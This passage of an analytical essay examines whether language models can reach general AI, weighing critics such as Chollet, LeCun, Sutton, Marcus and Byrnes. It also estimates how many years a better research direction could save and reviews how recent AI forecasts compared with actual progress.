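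Some of the early failures came from the test setup. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test in July, when the software discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping that reasoning and summarizing old material instead of cutting it off. With those settings the model reached 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer as fair, but not software built for the test.

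The best reason to doubt these scores is that companies can train for a type of puzzle without seeing the puzzles on the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with its result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on the previous model much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Chollet would expect this pattern from a system with skill but not much intelligence, although one private test isn't enough to settle the question.

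His own competition also gives him some support. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 this year, and the winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so small teams matched what the largest companies had achieved a few months earlier. However, entries in these competitions often contain small language models, so the results are not a clean comparison of research directions.

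Chollet is still dissatisfied with the field's priorities. In the March interview, he attributed the success of coding agents to automatic tests that check whether a program works, not to greater fluid intelligence. He wanted some of the investment to move to genetic algorithms and to neglected research from the 1970s and 1980s. He also speculated that the core of an AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code that draw on a large store of knowledge.

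### LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Byrnes

Four other critics agree with Chollet that something is missing but disagree about what. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start a company. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and Steven Byrnes is a physicist who now works on AI safety.

| Critic | What current AI lacks | Proposed method | Date |
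|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | An understanding of how the physical world behaves | Models that learn from video to predict the results of actions | In January 2025, 3 to 5 years until a new kind of system replaces language models |
| Sutton | Goals, and learning that never stops | Learning from the results of its own actions | In 2015, a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and 50% by 2040 |
| Marcus | Reliable reasoning with abstract rules | Neural networks combined with symbols and logic | In 2022, offered to bet against AGI by the end of 2029 |
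| Byrnes | The ability to build up new understanding without human examples | Learning algorithms like those in the brain | No firm date |

LeCun has called language models "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence, as Freethink reports. One of his arguments is that errors build up because a language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. If each has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer *n* words long stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has almost no chance.

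LeCun's calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are permanent, which doesn't fit current models. Reasoning models often backtrack after making a mistake. If the formula described them well, longer reasoning would make their answers worse, but o3 did better on ARC when it used more computing. METR's measurements of tasks that take people many hours are also evidence against the formula.

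LeCun's argument about data is stronger. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that vision delivers about two million bytes a second to the brain. That adds up to about 115 trillion bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, and most of it is about objects, movement and cause. The calculation shows that text leaves out a lot, but general AI may not need it. Much of what a child sees repeats what the child saw a moment earlier, and people who are born blind develop general intelligence without any visual data.

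LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which predicts a summary of what will happen next in a scene and ignores details such as the movement of every leaf. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a world model released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is below 90% (one nine) reliability, and nobody has shown that the method leads to general reasoning.

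LeCun also thinks that institutions choose research directions poorly. New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024) reprints his argument that because small improvements are easier and less risky to work on, research managers should protect promising rogue projects from senior executives. Companies that must earn back enormous investments in language models probably find that advice hard to follow.

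Sutton objects that language models learn to imitate what people write, which in his view leaves them with no goal in the world and no way to find out from experience that they were wrong. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that AI will have to learn mainly from what happens when it acts. Their example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. Supporters of larger language models often cite Sutton's earlier essay "The Bitter Lesson" in their favor, but he disagrees with them.

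Sutton's group also has experimental evidence that standard networks are bad at learning continually. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of simple image tasks, one after another. In one version, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. But a modest change to existing methods, resetting a few little-used units at each step, largely prevented the decline.

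Companies have also moved partway toward Sutton's position by training models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is a form of learning from experience. But this training happens before release, and a model in use doesn't keep learning in the way Sutton thinks necessary.

Marcus has argued since at least 2018 that neural networks handle patterns well but rules badly, and that they need to work with symbols, as algebra and computer programs do. The clearest success for this idea is DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in 2024. A language model suggested new points and lines, and a logic program worked out what followed. But in 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while writing their proofs in ordinary language, with no separate logic program.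 Marcus replies that models that write and run code already use symbols. If that counts, researchers have adopted his idea by giving language models symbolic tools rather than by replacing the models.

Marcus proposed a test in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would fail at least three of five tasks in 2029. Musk didn't take it up. The tasks were to follow a film, follow a novel, cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2022 on every task except cooking, and Marcus would lose if it could do three of the five.

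Byrnes bases his case on the brain, which learns new subjects for decades without a library of correct examples. He expects general AI to come from algorithms that resemble those of the cortex, together with built-in drives that work like hunger or curiosity. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he argues that once researchers have the right algorithm, it may take very little further work to get from a system that seems unimportant to one far more capable than people. If so, researchers would get little warning from the METR trend or any other measure of language models. His view is also hard to test, because he predicts a lack of visible progress. Unlike the others, Byrnes isn't urging the field to hurry, because he thinks such a system would be very dangerous.

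### What the AAAI survey asked

Many people share these critics' doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report it published in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The wording of this statement doesn't show that AGI is far away or that language models are a dead end, though people often quote it as evidence for one or the other. "Scaling up" could mean only more computing and data, or it could include the new training methods that companies add with every generation. "Current AI approaches" could mean language models or everything the field does. The statement also gives no date, so the 76% could include both people who expect AGI in 2030 after one more important idea and people who expect it in 2130.

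Chollet would presumably agree with them, despite his forecast of 2030. Freethink reports that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he doesn't think scaling up language models will lead to AGI. Altman and Chollet could both give this answer, so it doesn't show whether someone wants a new research direction or wants to improve the present one.

About two thirds of the survey's respondents worked in universities, where few people can train the largest models, and they answered before most of the results of the past year and a half. The survey is good evidence that most academic researchers expected AI to need something more than scale. But AAAI didn't ask whether whatever was missing could be added to current systems, or how many years a different approach would save, so the survey doesn't show whether they also wanted a change of research direction.

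### The case that present methods are enough

Supporters of present methods point out that the critics' list of impossible tasks keeps getting shorter. Language models began by predicting text. Companies then trained them to follow instructions, reason step by step, use tools such as web browsers, and work for hours on a single task. Each step needed new ideas but built on the same kind of network, and usually came from the same companies.

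The results in mathematics are the strongest part of this case. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s, so the model couldn't have retrieved a proof from memory. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines. It states that if no single line holds two parts of a network together, one can always choose a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice.

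This refutes the strongest version of Chollet's argument, that language models only fetch stored solutions. Later events have weakened another of his examples. In 2024 he said that a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in New York or London, and that engineers had to train it separately for each city. Waymo still prepares carefully for each new place, but it opened in three cities at once this September.

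The model that proved the conjecture scored 7.8% on games that people find fairly easy. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls this result both scandalously bad and scandalously good. The score was about 18 times that of the previous version, from three months earlier. A system can evidently be superhuman at research mathematics but poor at working out an unfamiliar game, so success in one is weak evidence about the other. Mathematics also suits current methods unusually well, because a computer can often check the answer.

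Continual learning is one of at least three abilities that remain in doubt. Most systems still make up for poor long-term memory by keeping notes. ARC Prize's standard setup let GPT-6 Astra carry forward notes of its own choosing, which was enough for a short game. Nobody knows whether notes can replace what an employee learns in five years at a company. If they can, continual learning needs better software around the model rather than a new research direction.

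Current models also need far more data than people do. A typical 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, about 150,000 times as many. This need for data may not delay AI much in subjects with plenty of text or answers that can be checked automatically, but it matters in work where examples are scarce and mistakes are serious.

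AI is probably furthest behind in physical skill. A shortage of capable robots would delay HLMI, but not AGI under the many definitions that leave out physical tasks. LeCun's criticism is therefore much more relevant to forecasts of HLMI than to forecasts of AGI that use those definitions.

Even if the critics are right about what is missing, language models might still be the fastest way to find it. AI already speeds up research at the leading companies, and an AI that was good enough at research could discover the learning algorithm that Sutton or Byrnes has in mind. This works only if the models become good at choosing what to investigate, and the evidence on that is mixed. Putting nearly all of the field's money into language models is a bet that this will happen before people working on other approaches find what is missing.

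## How many years a better research direction is worth

People who think the field is on the wrong path seldom say how many years a better one would save, and Chollet gave no calculation for his figure of 5 to 10. If a better direction does the same things with less computing, a short formula converts the computing saved into years. If it supplies an ability that present methods can't reach with any amount of computing, the years saved depend on how long people would otherwise take to find it.

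### From computing saved to years saved

A new method's compute-equivalent gain, *G*, is how many times as much computing the old method would need to match it. If the old method takes ten months to reach a result that the new one reaches in one month on the same machines, *G* is 10.

Suppose general AI needs an amount *E* of effective compute and the field has *E*₀ today. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is ln(*E*/*E*₀) / ln(*g*) years. The new method multiplies *E*₀ by *G*, which shortens the wait by

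years saved = ln(*G*) / ln(*g*)

The saving depends on how quickly the field would have made up the difference anyway, not on how much computing general AI requires, because *E* has dropped out. A tenfold gain saves about 2.1 years if effective compute triples every year, but only 0.9 years if it grows twelvefold a year.

Recent growth is close to the faster figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that better methods contribute another factor of 2 to 6 a year. Multiplying the two gives a *g* of 10 to 30, so a tenfold gain saves between eight months and a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that methods and data now improve about tenfold a year, which would make *g* about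 50.

| Gain (*G*) | Only methods improve (*g* = 3) | Only computing grows (*g* = 5) | Both (*g* = 12) | Both, with Ho's guess (*g* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The formula can also be used to find the gain a method needs to save a given number of years. When *g* is 12, saving five years takes a gain of 12⁵, or about 250,000-fold, and saving ten takes about 62 billion-fold. If OpenAI really set the field back 5 to 10 years, the field must have lost an ability, because no plausible loss of efficiency is that large.

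A more efficient method saves more time when computing power grows slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's total supply of AI computing, which they can't do forever. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate while the efficiency of methods kept tripling each year, a tenfold gain in efficiency would save 1.1 years. If a law or a shortage stopped the growth in computing, the same gain would save 2.1 years.

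The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that a better method multiplies computing by the same factor at every scale, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies as a weakness of estimates built on effective compute. The second is that the method adds to the usual flow of improvements, which *g* already includes. If the field would soon have found something as good anyway, the method saves less time than the formula gives.

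### Abilities that more computing can't buy

The formula doesn't work for a method that makes a new ability possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a test on which scoring 50% takes less and less computing, while the best achievable score stays at 75%. If a new method then scores 90%, *G* has no finite value, because the old method couldn't match that score with any amount of computing. The time saved is however long the field would have taken to find another way past 75%.

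It is often unclear which kind of advance a method is. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some tests. Ho puts their gain at roughly tenfold, based on tests on which older models already did fairly well. On the first ARC test, where o3 far outscored GPT-4o, nobody knows whether ten times the computing power would have closed the gap without the new training.

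Other methods make larger training runs possible without much reducing the computing needed for a given result. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, puts techniques for moving data between chips and saving memory in this group. They have a small *G*, but without them computing might not have kept growing fivefold a year. Their value is in *g*, which measurements of efficiency gains don't capture.

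### What the transformer was worth

The switch to the transformer in 2017 is the best recent test of how much a change of direction can save, because researchers have measured it in two ways. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published results from 2012 to 2023 on how well 231 models predicted standard collections of text. It fits a curve in which errors fall as models and training data grow, and the same model size or amount of data reduces errors more each year. It estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed score halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), so methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year.

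They then let the curve shift for transformers and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so growth in compute alone would have taken 1.4 years to match that gain, or from 0.8 to 2.7 years across the interval.

Their curve makes the transformer almost equally helpful at every scale, with a gain of 6.6 times at the computing budgets of a few years ago and 7.2 times at much larger ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small transformers alongside long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two trends gives a gain of about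 77 times at the computing budgets typical of 2017 and 352 times at those of 2023.

A gain of 352 is worth 4.2 years if computing grows fourfold each year. If the field had stayed with LSTMs, its models in 2023 would have been roughly as capable as transformers trained with the computing of 2019. But the experiments used about 100,000 times less computing than the large models to which their results are extrapolated, and a small error in the slope becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, so some of the gap may exist because few researchers tried to improve them.

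The two studies' estimates of the time the transformer saved range from one to four years. The transformer is the most successful change of direction in language modeling so far, so anyone who expects a more efficient method to save ten years is predicting a far larger gain than any the field has seen.

The experiments also show how unevenly methods improve. When the researchers removed smaller improvements from a transformer one at a time, most were worth less than a factor of two. Improvements also overlap: multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but together they gave a 7.9-fold gain. The study estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of that gain, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 16%. If the future resembles this, a steady trend in efficiency describes progress poorly,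 and most progress will depend on whether somebody finds another improvement as large as the transformer.

### Newer measurements of progress in methods

More recent studies disagree widely about how fast methods improve. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, reports an experiment that combined each year's public model recipe with each year's public training data. From 2019 to 2025, better data gave the same improvement as 12.0 times more computing, and better recipes the same as 3.7 times more. With computing growing fivefold a year, the better data was equivalent to about a year and a half of that growth and the better recipes to about ten months. The test runs were small and left out whatever companies keep secret, but every recipe was a version of the transformer, so the result is a reasonable estimate of what refining a single research direction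 achieves.

Gundlach analyzed a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which methods improved about 1.6-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that better methods cut the cost of running finished models about threefold a year.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the least computing any developer used to match a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

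| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small training runs, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach | A contest to train a small model quickly | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to the computing of 2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Published results for 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | About 3 |
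| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including the newest stages | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching an ability that already exists | 16 to 60 |

MIRI's figure is the least suitable for the formula because a company that is catching up can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which doesn't help to reach an ability that no model has yet. Ho also acknowledges that the other estimates, including his own, are weak. His 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

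Because of the logarithm, the answer varies less than the rates of improvement in the table. With computing also growing fivefold, a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth 13 months at the lowest rate and five months at the highest. Nobody knows the rate at which methods improve to within a factor of ten, but a tenfold gain is worth roughly a year on almost any estimate, as long as computing keeps growing at its present rate.

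### Waiting for a missing idea

Chollet, Sutton and the other critics mostly think that AI is missing an idea, which requires a different calculation. If the field has a chance *p* of finding the idea in any year, the chance that it has found it within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The median wait is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*), which is 6.6 years if *p* is 10% and 3.1 years if *p* is 20%.

Suppose a better research direction doubles the yearly chance of finding the idea from 10% to 20%, and turning the idea into a working system takes another five years. The median time to a working system then falls from 11.6 years to 8.1, a difference of three and a half years. But if sufficient hardware arrives only in year 12, the median is 12 years with either direction, because the system has to wait for the hardware.

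| | 10% chance a year | 20% chance a year | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of the idea | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Median with five years of development | 11.6 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Median if hardware arrives in year 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Year by which arrival is 90% likely, with the same hardware | 26.9 | 15.3 | 11.5 |

In the last row, a system can be ready by year 12 only if someone finds the idea by year 7. The chance of that is 52% at the lower rate and 79% at the higher one. A better direction can therefore make a very long wait much less likely even if the median date stays the same. A forecaster who gives only a median could miss this effect and conclude that research direction doesn't matter.

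All the numbers here are invented, and the yearly chance is the hardest to estimate because nobody can count how often the field has found an idea of this kind. If present methods are enough, the saving is zero whatever the other numbers are.

### Neural networks before 2012

The neglect of neural networks is the standard example of a field that wasted years on the wrong direction. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto promoted them for decades "despite near-universal skepticism". In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from his group, mislabeled 16.4% of the images in the annual ImageNet contest. Every entry in the two previous years had mislabeled at least 25%, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

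Better ideas would have helped earlier. Ho and colleagues describe how Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits and cut its errors by 60% by training it with modern techniques, without changing its size. They also cite a study that found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the computing. If chips double in performance every two years, that gain equals about 11 years of hardware progress, so a team with the methods of 2019 could have matched AlexNet in about 2001.

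That team would have had nothing to train it on. Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* explains that neural networks couldn't consistently beat other methods until the web provided far more data and graphics chips provided enough computing power. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other work, and the ImageNet contest began in 2010. By then computing power was no longer the obstacle, since AlexNet needed only two graphics cards for less than a week. The neglect of neural networks probably delayed this result by two years if ImageNet was the last thing missing, or by up to six if CUDA was.

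A field more interested in neural networks might have collected the data and written the software sooner, in which case the delay was longer. But the forum essay *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* finds no single action that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, and suggests only broad support for the organizations that build shared tools.

Hardware is also less of a fixed barrier than the year-12 example implies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* calculates that 16 million of the graphics cards used for AlexNet, costing about $5 billion, could have trained a model as big as GPT-4 in three months. The hardware for GPT-4 was therefore on sale in 2012 for roughly 12 times what OpenAI's cluster later cost, but nobody had the transformer or a reason to spend the money. A convincing idea can bring the hardware date forward by persuading people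 to pay more.

### The hardware lottery

Nvidia designed its graphics chips to draw images, and they happened to suit neural networks. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) calls it a hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it may be no better than its rivals. She argues from the early history of computing that such lotteries can delay progress, since a good idea may have to wait for a machine that can run it.

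Today the most successful research direction also influences which chips are built next. According to a blog post from SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, modern chips are especially good at the large matrix multiplications that commercial neural networks need, which makes an unusual idea risky and unlikely to succeed. In the missing-idea model, each direction therefore has its own hardware date. The popular direction gets new chips every year, while an unpopular one may go without suitable chips indefinitely. Comparing their results would then make the popular direction look better than it is.

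The transformer's lead over the LSTM doesn't come only from the hardware lottery. A transformer can process a whole passage at once, which suits graphics chips, but Gundlach and colleagues compared designs by arithmetic operations instead of hours, so running faster on modern chips gave neither design an advantage. The hardware lottery is a good reason to doubt that the field has tested the alternatives fairly, but it is weaker evidence that any particular alternative would have won.

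### Computing against clever design

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that research direction, in the sense of clever design, matters less than researchers like to think. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into programs, which helped for a while. Search and learning, general methods that could use more computing, then overtook those programs. If he is right, faster chips may make an ingenious design irrelevant even if a researcher spent five years on it.

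The best recent evidence on his side is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, comparing their scores on a broad exam with their training compute, release date and developer. Training compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field gave only a 7.5-fold gain. For the years before, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale.

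Neither result shows that a different research direction would have had little effect. Nearly all the models that Mertens and colleagues studied were transformers, so the data contain almost no variation in direction. Even within this family, some developers of smaller models got up to 61 times as much out of their computing as others.

The essay also recommends a research direction when it tells researchers to choose methods that keep improving with more computing. Such methods differ greatly. LSTMs and transformers both learn from data with little human knowledge built in, but the estimated gap between them grows from 8-fold to 352-fold as computing increases, which makes the choice between them more important.

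### Multiple discovery

Another reason to think research direction matters little is that somebody usually finds an idea once the groundwork for it exists. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and the telephone. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem unique only because others working on them stopped when they heard the news. In AI, several people worked out backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, between about 1970 and the mid-1980s. More recently, DeepSeek soon matched OpenAI's first reasoning model.

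In the missing-idea model, multiple discovery means *p* is high even if any one laboratory looks elsewhere. This is a strong argument against claims that a single company delayed the field by many years. It is weaker when nearly everyone looks in the same place, because people tend to make the same discovery when they work on the same problem with the same tools. A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out ideas that nobody has found yet.

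Multiple discovery doesn't guarantee that anyone will use an idea soon, either. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists ignored them for 34 years, until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. Backpropagation had a similar but milder delay. In both cases the field could have saved more time by paying attention to an existing idea than by looking for a new one.

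### Choosing a direction in advance

Researchers have to pick a direction before knowing the outcome. Minsky and Winston picked wrongly, and small experiments don't always show which direction is better. In the smallest tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer looked like a good but not revolutionary improvement, and its full advantage would have appeared only with enormously more computing. They suggest that some methods could even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Ho adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

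Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. The founder of the contest that Gundlach analyzed says some of the winning tricks probably won't work on bigger models.

Developing an idea often takes little computing, however. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing their inventors had used. Half could have been developed with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight modern chips. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the improvements that work without much computing gave at most a 3.5-fold gain, while the most valuable ones needed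 scale. A university can therefore invent a promising method, but will usually need a large company or a government to test how well it works.

### A narrower field and the value of spreading bets

Some evidence suggests that the field explores less than it could. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos analyzed the topics of AI preprints in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) and found that diversity had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic work. Their data predate ChatGPT, and concentration on language models has probably increased since. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow, though he now runs a company that depends on this being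 true.

A simple model shows when a field should divide its funding among several research directions. Suppose there are five possible directions and only one contains the missing idea. If the whole field worked on the right one, it would have a 20% chance of success each year. If the field picks one at random and never switches, it has an 80% chance of never finding the idea.

If the field divides its money equally among five directions and progress is proportional to money, the yearly chance is 4% and the median wait is 17 years. But large teams duplicate each other's work. If progress grows only with the square root of the money, a fifth of the budget produces 45% of the progress that the full budget would, the yearly chance is about 9%, and the median wait falls to 7.4 years. Concentrating the money on one direction would then do better only if the field were more than about 62% sure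 that it had picked the right one.

Many people at the leading companies are that confident in language models, and it is reasonable for them to concentrate their spending. The square root is also only an assumption. If an idea can be shown to work only in a billion-dollar training run, splitting the budget five ways could leave every direction without a proper test. Barnett's findings suggest a compromise, in which the field funds the cheap early stages of many directions and large tests of only a few. Even 5% of the money now spent on language models would pay for a lot of early work.

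### When AI does the searching

AI could speed up the search in any direction, which would make the original choice less important. Suppose that after two years AI makes the search for the missing idea four times as fast. If the chance of finding it starts at 10% a year, the median wait falls from 6.6 years to 3.1, and if it starts at 20%, the wait falls from 3.1 years to 2.3. Doubling the initial chance then saves about ten months instead of three and a half years. Similarly, in the conversion formula, if AI doubles the pace of progress, as METR estimates it nearly has at Anthropic, ln(*g*) doubles and any gain in efficiency is worth half as many years.

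Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. AI would have to take over more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people would limit progress. It would also have to need less computing to run, or there wouldn't be enough computing for all the work it took on. Both happened fast enough in 49% of his simulations. In the rest, the usual obstacle was that efficiency improved too slowly. He estimated that each doubling of research effort gave 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the threshold for continued acceleration, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

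The model leaves out the computing that experiments require, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles. This omission matters especially for a new direction. If a method's value appears only at large scale, a million AI researchers would still have to wait for computers to test it. Epoch AI also published a report in July 2026 arguing that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

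AI systems that do research may also speed up work on language models more than the search for a different approach, because they are still better at tasks with checkable answers than at choosing what to investigate. If that continues, language models will reach their limits sooner, wherever those limits are. Finding any idea that general AI still needs would then take up a larger share of the remaining wait, and would still depend on where people had chosen to look.

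## Why driving forecasts ran early and recent AI forecasts ran late

Most of the well-known forecasts for driverless cars gave dates that were too early. Since 2022, AI has mostly passed tests, earned revenue and proved theorems sooner than forecasters expected. These two records give reason to adjust forecasts of general AI in opposite directions, so it matters why the errors differed and whether either cause applies to general AI.

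### How the AI forecasts scored

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

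Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress in his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
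|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath score | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
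| *AI 2027* | Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

All but the first forecast come from Todd's review, and the LEAP experts' medians are from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the groups didn't all answer the same questions. His ranking is therefore rough, though an older tournament supports part of it.

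The 169 superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 were about AI scores on three standard tests and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts in the field 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Those two forecasts have squared-error scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and always saying 50% earns 0.25.

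Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' trouble was specific to AI. They tend to assume that things will change slowly, which is usually right. In the tournament, a rule that predicted no change and a rule that extended the existing trend each did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

People who expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media posts, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 88% on a coding test where the result was 80.9%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test where the result was 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined rate of $16 billion a year, but the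 actual rate was $30.4 billion.

The forecasters' good result on FrontierMath was partly due to timing. OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was still open, that o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already higher than the median 2025 forecast submitted before the announcement.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would fall partway back to the older trend. He also treated a rise in scores from 2% to 4% as closer to a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic scale it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

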